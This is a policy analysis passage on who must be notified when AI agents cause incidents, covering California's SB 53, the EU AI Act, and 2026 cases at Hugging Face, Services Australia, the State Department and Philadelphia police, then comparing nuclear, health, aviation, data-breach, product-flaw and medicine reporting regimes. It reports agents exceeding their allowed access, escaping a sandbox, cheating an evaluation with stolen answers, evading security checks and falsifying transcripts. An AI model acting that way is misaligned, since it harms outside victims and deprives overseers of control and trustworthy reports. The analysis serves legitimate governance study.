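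The separation is sensible because a company may be more willing to set ambitious goals if missing one does not lead to a fine. But it also lets Anthropic delete its promise to notify the US government without changing its SB 53 framework. In the December announcement, Anthropic praised the act for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments, but the act protects only commitments that it requires or that a company includes in its framework. The notification clause was in the voluntary policy, so the act did not protect it.

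SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. The framework must cover subjects such as risk assessment and the security of model weights, but the act does not require companies to promise to notify a government about a dangerous capability. A cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving that promise out, or writing "aim to" instead of "will".

The act lets a developer make a material change to its published framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore withdraw a promise to notify a government before any model triggered it, though it would have to explain why.

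The act can still apply to voluntary policies in a limited way. Kodama and Chen list false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk among the possible violations. If a company falsely claimed to have warned an agency about a dangerous model, the state might have a case even if the original promise was voluntary.

### Could anyone prove a breach?

The phrase "appropriate authorities" is probably too vague to enforce unless another law identifies those authorities. Suppose a developer copied Google DeepMind's clause into its SB 53 framework. To enforce it, the California Attorney General would have to show that the company had assessed a risk as unmitigated and material, that sharing information would have helped, and that the company had made no real attempt to share it. If the company had briefed any agency in any country, it could argue that it considered that agency appropriate.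 The state would then have to prove that the choice was unreasonable, and the clause provides no test for that.

Complete silence would be easier to challenge, but the Attorney General would still need evidence of what the company knew, which an employee might provide. Kodama and Chen point out that California law protects all employees based in the state, including those outside the safety team, if they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of SB 53.

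Anthropic's 2025 clause would have been much easier to enforce if it had been part of a binding framework. Anthropic publicly announced when it activated its ASL-3 protections, so the trigger was easy to verify. The Attorney General could have asked for a copy of the notice and the name of the agency that received it. The parties might have argued over whether that agency was "relevant", but a company that had contacted no one in the US government would have had no defence.

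OpenAI's clause is precise when the underlying law is. If the company missed California's 15-day deadline, the framework would add little, because OpenAI would already have violated SB 53. The framework could matter more if OpenAI failed to send a report it owed to the EU's AI Office. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had broken its California framework by not reporting to an "appropriate" authority in Europe. OpenAI could reply that its Irish subsidiary is responsible for EU compliance and that the clause, read literally, only promises to gather information for a report, and a court might well agree.

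A foreign government could not bring the case itself, because only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If a developer promised to notify "appropriate authorities" and never contacted Germany or Australia, regulators there could complain to California, but they would have to persuade the Attorney General that the company should have notified a German or Australian office.

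## Who was told when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026?

Three disclosures from 2026 have enough public dates to show who learned of an incident and when. In June, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

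Delays in the table run from the first day of each event unless the row gives another starting point. "By" marks the latest possible date if the exact date isn't public.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia | Visa forms | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 9–13 July | 19 June | August 2025 and May 2026 | 18 July |
| Developer's discovery | By 21 July | By 12 August | Not public | 28 September |
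| Developer's notice to the victim | By 21 July | 10 September | 8 October | 7 October |
| Developer's notice to governments | European Commission by 23 July | Services Australia on 10 September | State Department on 8 October, White House by 10 October | City police on 7 October, White House by 10 October |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September | 9 October | 9 October |
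| AI-specific duty to notify | Probably Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | None in Australia | None clear | None clear |
| Delay before discovery | At most 12 days | At most 54 days | Unknown | 72 days |
| Delay from discovery to victim's notice | Unclear | At least 29 days | Unknown | 9 days |
| Total delay before victim's notice | At most 12 days | 83 days | More than 13 months for the first forms | 81 days |
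| Total delay before public disclosure | 7 days | At most 97 days | More than 13 months for the first forms | 83 days |

A rule about whom to notify can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, similarly points out that the Philadelphia case involves at least three different "clocks". Anthropic took 72 days to discover that incident and nine more to tell the police. Hugging Face learned of its breach much sooner, but only because its own staff caught the attack.

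### Hugging Face

During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the breach and said it had told law enforcement, although it didn't yet know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

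A European Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That description does not specify how many agencies OpenAI contacted or in which countries.

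A week after OpenAI's announcement, Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agents had accessed its systems as well as Hugging Face's. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four services. OpenAI did not name the services but said it would notify their owners directly. A national cyber agency with an early report could have warned other likely targets, so notifying one might have helped these companies, even though the choice of recipient made little difference to Hugging Face.

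### Did California's law cover the breach?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Writing for LawAI, a legal research organisation, they tested the breach against the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the category for deceptive models, which requires no harm, could apply. An incident must meet all of that category's several conditions.

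It is unclear whether the agents were being deceptive. They tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after escaping its restrictions, which looks deceptive, but they may have just been using every means available to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena had no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

New evidence would make it much easier for a lawyer to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack independently, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that some agents also falsified their own transcripts.

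The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, and had not designed it to produce an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the breach arguably meets this condition. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

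The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena accept that better hacking skills make an agent's actions more consequential, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. They consider the breach far short of the mass injury or damage described in the statute.

A developer could decide in good faith that the breach fell short of this condition, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove otherwise. It is also reasonable to argue that the breach met the condition, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The Next Web reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, and OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

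SB 53 also applies only to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack passed that threshold. If it did not, California might have to rely on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

These uncertainties matter because a developer has only 15 days to report. Counting from 21 July, the deadline would have passed on 5 August, three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report on the attack. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must determine whether a model was deceptive or dangerous before it has to report. They argue that the report should help officials answer those questions.

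#### Would another recipient have changed anything?

California received no report because the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law already clearly names the state office to notify, so changing the recipient would not have helped. LawAI recommends that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. The state may move in this direction, since an executive order has directed officials to propose a definition that covers incidents like this one. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

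A lower reporting threshold could have led to a report before the attack. An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their test environment, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Under a 72-hour limit, a report on the June alert would have been due on 30 June, nine days before the attack began. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was almost over.

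This assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised the alert as reportable. The people on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so they might also have decided that nobody outside the company needed to know.

California says its investigators eventually learned of many more incidents than OpenAI had made public. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, International Business Times UK reports. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI company faces the same problem.

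### Why the European Commission heard about it

OpenAI notified the Commission even though it had some room to argue that the AI Act did not require a report. LawAI explains that the only relevant harm in the Act's definition of a serious incident was "serious harm to property", which appears to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the EU's Code of Practice also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither can change the Act, but OpenAI had signed the Code.

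It was also unclear which models the Act covers. The Next Web suggests that Article 55 might not apply to the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. LawAI responds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, so Sol's involvement could bring the whole attack under the reporting duty, including the internal model's part. This reading is sensible, but it would not cover an attack that involved only unreleased models. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were questioning whether the Act needed an update to cover models still in testing.

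OpenAI's record on other incidents is mixed, so the existence of a clear recipient may not explain the Commission's early notice. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on this incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

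The Commission received an incident report about DseWiki, a German website that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the agents made 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived.

It was equally clear in all three cases who should receive a report, so something else must explain why OpenAI filed none on RubyGems. LawAI suggests the reason was uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident. Publicity may also have been a factor, because Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI came forward.

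The Commission's legal powers mattered after it was notified. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A recipient without such powers would have had to rely on the companies to volunteer more.

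### Services Australia

The best record of this case is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. The agent entered the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs.

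At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. On Monday 14 September they started checking whether the vulnerability was real, and they confirmed it the next day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The breach was public by 24 September, as Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) shows.

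The way OpenAI presented the breach may have slowed the response. Its email concerned a "security vulnerability", and although it made clear that a model had accessed the server, staff first treated it as a report of a software flaw to verify. Senior officials might have learned of the breach sooner if the email had begun by stating clearly that an AI agent had broken into a government system.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact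 their "technical counterparties" instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI waited at least 29 days because it wanted more facts, but that doesn't justify the delay. Services Australia could inspect its own servers, so calling the agency early would probably have helped OpenAI establish what had happened. Kwon accepted that it is better to notify people with partial information, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

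#### The effect of a different recipient

The officials with national responsibility for cybersecurity learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least 29 more to send the email, and the news took another nine days to reach those officials. A duty to notify the affected state's national cyber agency would probably have removed most of those last nine days, which were about a tenth of the total.

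A duty to notify "relevant authorities" would have achieved much less. Services Australia ran the portal and was plainly relevant, so OpenAI could have sent the same email to the same inbox and claimed to have complied. If OpenAI had only had to notify its home government, the report would have gone to Washington, and Australia would have relied on American officials to pass it on.

A deadline would have saved more time than any of these clauses. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, its report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Australia imposed no such requirement. The EU's AI Act might conceivably have applied, but LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the European Commission's AI Office. If OpenAI had reported it there in August, the Commission would have known about a breach of an Australian government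 system before Australia did.

OpenAI reported a later incident much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, though no new law required it to. OpenAI had begun to monitor its training runs in real time and had decided to notify people before it fully understood an incident. It was also under intense scrutiny in Australia that week, so the case doesn't show how quickly it would notify a government when under less scrutiny or in a smaller country.

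By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. Finding the right contact at each one takes some work, which is another reason for each country to have a reliable office that can pass warnings on.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its models' activity in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and moving on to less serious cases, and published its report on 9 October. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company notified each agency involved and briefed the White House on the cases that affected federal, state and local government.

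#### The visa forms

In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a department official who reported 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not hacked.

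Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October, the day before it published its report. If PJ Media has the year right, the first forms were more than 13 months old by then. Hoefer mentions May and August without giving a year. If the August forms date from 2026, the oldest case would be the May case, and the longest delay would be about five months.

The date Anthropic discovered the forms isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from late detection. In any case, a different recipient clause would have changed little, because the victim was a department of Anthropic's home government and notifying it also informed the federal government.

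#### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen websites. It submitted an invented tip to a site that collects information about unsolved murders. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

Anthropic discovered its AI model's false homicide tip on 28 September, told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, closer to three months than two.

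Anthropic had no clear AI-specific duty to report either case. The submissions injured nobody and would not have met California's threshold. The White House did not demand immediate disclosure of incidents until 9 October, after Anthropic had contacted both the State Department and the police. Later that month, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance that included channels for reporting such incidents to them. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look like what the guidance calls a "control incident", in which an agent crosses a boundary set by its operator. The category includes events that affect nobody outside the company, so it could cover many incidents that the state laws miss.

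The two cases show that a clause identifying only a country can leave unclear which body there needs the report. Both incidents happened in the United States, but one affected a federal department and the other a city police force. Philadelphia's detectives would not have learned from a report to a federal office that a witness statement was false. If the tip had got past the spam filter, they would have needed that information long before the White House did.

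A duty to notify the affected public body would have covered both cases. But Anthropic notified those bodies voluntarily, and with a duty the police would have heard at most nine days sooner, because Anthropic did not learn of the tip until 28 September.

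## How do other industries decide which government is told?

Governments already have detailed rules on who must be told about an accident abroad, because radiation, disease and aircraft crossed borders long before AI agents did. Three of the regimes below are agreements between states, covering nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air accidents. The other three are EU laws that require companies to report data breaches, flaws in digital products and the side effects of medicines.

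| Hazard | Who reports | Recipient | Connecting factor | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | The state responsible for the facility | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states at risk | Where the radiation may spread | "Forthwith" |
| Disease outbreak | The state where the outbreak occurs | The World Health Organization (WHO) | None needed, because the rules name WHO | 24 hours from the state's assessment |
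| Air accident | The state where the accident happens | Up to four other states and, for larger aircraft, the UN's aviation agency | Where the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer are | Minimum of delay |
| Personal data breach | The organisation responsible for the data | One lead authority, or several national ones | The organisation's main establishment in the EU, or else where the affected people live | 72 hours, where feasible |
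| Flaw in a digital product | The manufacturer | A national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The main establishment, or else a ranked list | 24 hours for an early warning |
| Side effect of a medicine | The company licensed to sell it | EudraVigilance, a European database | None needed, because the law names the database | 15 days if serious |

### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, two days after the explosion and after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text from the Centre for International Law). It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

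The state responsible for the facility must then notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected. It can contact those states directly or through the IAEA. Either way, the IAEA must inform all parties to the treaty, its own members and any other state at risk. A country can therefore receive the warning even if it never joined the treaty or the notifying state overlooked it.

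"Physically affected" is a workable test for which governments to notify because scientists can forecast how radiation will spread. The notifying state must provide the location, the characteristics of the release and the weather conditions, so a neighbouring government can calculate its own risk. Each state must also have a point of contact available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list. By comparison, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

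The treaty's weakness is that it relies on the state where the accident happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, but no state had reported an accident. On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. Two days later, authorities in two Russian regions in the Urals denied any release. In November, Russia's weather service said it had measured the isotope in the southern Urals in late September.

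The IAEA said it could not locate the source of the ruthenium-106 release without a factual report from the state of origin, according to Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group. ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106* reports that European regulators' computer simulations put the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals. A commission set up by a Russian institute met twice in 2018 without agreeing on a source. The European regulators asked to take measurements on site, but Russia did not agree.

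Scientists have since strengthened the case for an accident in Russia. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* draws on about 1,300 measurements and attributes the release to a "sizeable, yet undeclared nuclear accident" at a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, found the material consistent with civilian nuclear activity. But no Russian facility has reported an incident, and the state nuclear company Rosatom says none occurred, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

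It is less clear that Russia broke the treaty. The state where an accident happens first judges whether the release could matter to another country's safety, and the amounts that reached the rest of Europe were small. Reporting a lesser accident is voluntary. The treaty also gives the IAEA no power to inspect a site, and a state must answer other states' questions only if it is already providing information, so a government that stays silent has fewer obligations than one that sends a partial warning.

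### Disease outbreaks

WHO's member states chose to notify a single central body, WHO itself. Under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, each state designates a national focal point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at all times. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a state has 48 hours to assess an outbreak on its territory with a standard decision tool, then 24 hours to notify WHO if the outbreak may constitute an international public health emergency. A hospital that finds the first case only has to tell its own health authorities.

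The place where the event occurs determines which state reports. In July 2026, Germany informed WHO of a confirmed Ebola case in an American aid worker evacuated there from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Germany had the patient, so it could report without first settling whether the case counted as American or Congolese. States must also report serious risks they notice outside their own territory, again within 24 hours, so WHO can still learn of an outbreak that the government where it occurred has missed or concealed.

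WHO can also act on unofficial reports of a possible emergency. It must ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. WHO used this power on 1 January 2020, when it asked China for information about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned of from public sources. China provided the information on 3 January, after the deadline. Even so, WHO could ask a state that was obliged to answer, which the IAEA could not do in the ruthenium case.

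#### What WHO may pass on

The regulations restrict onward sharing. WHO generally cannot make a state's notification available to other states until one of four conditions applies:

- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- It has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
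- The movement of people or goods requires immediate international controls.

WHO must also consult the state before sharing. These limits encourage governments to report early, since a notification doesn't automatically alarm every trading partner. But a neighbouring country may hear later than it would like.

Even so, many focal points are still nervous about reporting to WHO. For *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) surveyed all 196 participating states in late 2019 and received 121 responses. Of the respondents, 53 percent said that concern about how WHO would use the information affected how promptly they reported. Forty percent cited possible damage to their country's public image, and 33 percent cited tourism or trade.

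The survey also shows that a designated office may not be free to send a notice. Over 35 percent of the focal points needed clearance from other ministries or agencies, and 41 percent said a lack of authority affected timely reporting. More than 10 percent had no system to keep the office reachable at all times, although the regulations require it.

Most focal points (69 percent) said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and another 28 percent said they took 48 to 72 hours. The legal limit is 24 hours, so late reporting appears to be normal. The real figures may be worse, because the focal points were describing their own performance in a study commissioned by WHO.

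Participation is also a problem. The 2024 amendments to the regulations apply to 182 of the 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected them in July 2025. In the press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department (HHS) claimed that WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns. The amended text does not support this, because it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The rejection shows how hard it can be to keep every important country in one reporting system, even for a danger as familiar as disease.

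### Air accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, determines which countries are told about an accident by their connection to the aircraft. The country where the accident happens must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. If the aircraft is heavier than 2,250 kilograms, it must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If an aircraft designed and built in the United States, registered in Ireland and flown by a Spanish airline crashed in Kenya, Kenya would notify the United States, Ireland and Spain.

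Investigators can look up all of these facts within minutes, starting with the registration mark on the aircraft. Each notified state can also help the investigation by sending a representative with access to the airline's records or the manufacturer's engineers. If an aircraft comes down outside any state's territory, the state of registry leads the investigation. Malaysia therefore led the investigation into flight MH370, even though nobody knew where the aircraft was.

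The system worked even in January 2020, when Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. An American strike had killed Iran's most powerful general days earlier. Iran's accident investigators still formally notified their American counterparts by the next day, because the aircraft was a Boeing. But Iran first blamed the crash on a technical fault and did not admit to the shooting for three days.

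The same case exposed a gap in the list. Fifty-five of the dead were Canadian citizens, but a country does not become one of the four main recipients because its citizens were killed. Annex 13 gives priority to states that can explain an accident over states that suffered from it. The United States, where the aircraft was made, had a right to take part in the investigation, while Canada could only send an expert with limited access.

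Near misses are often reported through a separate channel. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the aviation regulator, as Bommasani and colleagues explain. NASA does not regulate airlines, so a pilot can admit a mistake without reporting it directly to the agency that issues penalties. This is one practical way to address the conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies to account, which Wei and Heim identified.

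### Personal data breaches

The GDPR requires the organisation responsible for personal data to notify a supervisory authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must do this within 72 hours of learning of the breach, where feasible. If the data processing crosses borders and the organisation has its main establishment in an EU country, it notifies the lead authority in that country, which then works with the other authorities concerned.

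The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in guidance revised in 2023 that a foreign organisation with no establishment in the Union must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one country. The organisation may therefore have to find out where those people live and contact more than twenty authorities within three days.

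An office in Europe does not always solve this. In 2024 the Board took the view that an office counts as the main establishment only if it decides how the organisation uses the data and can have those decisions carried out. A Californian company whose Irish staff only sell its product may still have to deal with each national authority separately. Companies benefit from this rule if they put decision-making power in Europe, which was probably the intention.

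Twitter reported a data breach late even though it had a lead authority to notify, Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In January 2019 it told the Commission about a bug that had made some private tweets public. The American parent company had known for several days before it told the Irish subsidiary that had to file the report. In December 2020 the Commission fined the company €450,000 for reporting late and keeping inadequate records. OpenAI also has an Irish subsidiary and a similar division of responsibility.

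In the hypothetical case, the first duty under the GDPR would probably fall on the victim, the German company, because it is responsible for the data on its server. It would notify its own supervisory authority if the developer's agent had exposed personal data. The developer might have a separate duty if it became responsible for data that the agent had copied. But a company can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about, and the GDPR does not clearly require a developer to warn a stranger whose computer its agent has entered.

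### Flaws in digital products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the most detailed rule for deciding which authority receives a report. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

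They file through one platform, which makes the notice available to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to one national response team. The manufacturer finds the right team by looking for its main establishment, which is the member state where it mostly makes decisions about the cybersecurity of its products. If that is unclear, it uses the member state where it has the most employees. A manufacturer with no main establishment in the Union goes down a ranked list and stops at the first entry that applies:

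1. The member state of the authorised representative that acts for the largest number of its products.
2. The member state of the importer that handles the most of its products.
3. The member state of the distributor that handles the most of its products.
4. The member state with the most users.

The ranking always produces one answer, even for a small software company on another continent. It does not depend on which country the attack hits worst, which would be difficult to determine within 24 hours.

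The manufacturer indicates in which member states it knows the product is available, and the response team that first receives the notice must pass it to the teams in those states without delay. That list of states is close to the information missing from California's incident form and the EU's Code of Practice for AI. But the automatic sharing ends at the EU's border, so the law would not require anyone to warn an Australian hospital that used the same product.

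The regime is too new to have much of a track record. Before its adoption, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that sending details of unrepaired flaws to many government agencies would attract hackers and spies. The final law lets the team that first receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases, on cybersecurity grounds. The same worry would apply to a report explaining how an AI agent escaped its controls, and it grows with the number of recipients.

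### Side effects of medicines

Drug companies used to report suspected side effects to national regulators under rules that varied between EU countries. Since November 2017, they have reported directly to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. The deadline is 15 days for serious cases and 90 days for non-serious cases in the EU. The database automatically forwards each European case to the regulator of the member state where the reaction occurred, and the agency shares data with WHO's monitoring centre in Sweden.

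Companies therefore report to one recipient, and national regulators still hear about their own patients. The arrangement also helps combine reports from different companies, a job that Schwab and colleagues found no one has in AI governance. In March 2021, EudraVigilance held 86 reports of unusual blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, out of about 25 million vaccinated in Europe. The agency reviewed these cases together, whereas a national regulator would have had only its own share. On 7 April, the agency concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect.

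A central database still depends on the reports that companies send. In 2012, British inspectors found about 80,000 reports from a patient support programme that the drug company Roche had not assessed for possible side effects. They included 15,161 deaths, though nobody had established whether the medicines had caused them. Roche knew where to send its reports, so naming the recipient more clearly would not have helped. Bommasani and colleagues similarly cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions in the United States.

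### Does the company report abroad, or does its government?

Under the nuclear, health and aviation rules, a company or hospital deals with a domestic authority, and governments warn other countries. Under the three EU laws, the company itself may have to report to a foreign authority.

Government-to-government reporting is easier for companies. A power station does not need to know which ministry in Vienna or Warsaw handles radiation, because its own government has a list of contacts. Reports can also reach countries that have no legal power over the company. But the company's own government gets a chance to suppress bad news. The ruthenium case is the clearest example of this risk, and the focal points that worried about tourism and their country's image had a similar motive to delay reporting.

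Companies have reasons to keep quiet too, but a regulator can penalise them. Ireland fined Twitter for reporting a few days late, while no regulator could fine China for missing WHO's deadline. Direct reporting works in the EU because its members share laws and control access to a market that most large companies want to serve, but there is no global equivalent.

The rules also differ on which government must send the warning. The nuclear treaty assigns this duty to the state where the danger originates, while the health regulations and Annex 13 assign it to the state where the event occurs. In the case of the hypothetical developer, the United States would have to warn Germany and Australia under the nuclear approach. Under the other approach, Germany and Australia would have to report the intrusions on their own territory, although they might not know that anything had happened.

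### Does the law name the recipient or give a rule for finding it?

Some regimes name the recipient (WHO and EudraVigilance), while the GDPR uses a rule to identify it. The remaining three regimes do both, naming a central body such as the IAEA or ENISA and using a rule to identify particular countries.

None of the six lets the reporter decide which authorities are "relevant". The nuclear treaty and the health regulations use that word for recipients only when the IAEA or WHO forwards some information to other international organisations. By then the central body already has the notice, so a poor choice of recipient does less damage.

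The rules also differ in how easily the reporter can apply them. An aircraft's registration and a company's main establishment can be checked before anything goes wrong, while the path of a radioactive cloud and where the victims of a data breach live become clear only afterwards. The nuclear treaty reduces the risk of error by having the IAEA inform all its members, but a foreign company under the GDPR must work out the full list of authorities itself.

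The rules also usually direct notices to a particular office. Nuclear and health authorities have contact points, and notices under the Cyber Resilience Act go to a designated response team. Without such offices, a requirement to notify "the authorities of the affected states" would work much less well.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that, of the industries it examines, nuclear energy is the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because both could cause harm too large for anyone to compensate. It acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons have physical constraints and centralised control that AI lacks, and responds that it is comparing AI with civil power stations. This is a fair answer for liability, but it does not help much with notification, because a power station also has a fixed address and a government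 that licensed it.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, similarly compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega argues that all of them could kill thousands of people in a short time, so their reporting rules are good models for AI. The proposal would require developers to notify "a government agency" within 24 hours. It draws only on American domestic rules, so it offers little guidance on which other countries should be notified. Similar severity is a good reason to copy a deadline, but which countries to notify depends on whether anyone can tell where the danger is.

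That is often difficult with AI. Copies of a model can run in several data centres at once, and an agent can enter computers far from any of them. Annex 13 can fall back on the state of registry when an aircraft disappears, but AI models have no international register. The developer registers planned in New York and Illinois will not show which company's agent has entered a particular computer.

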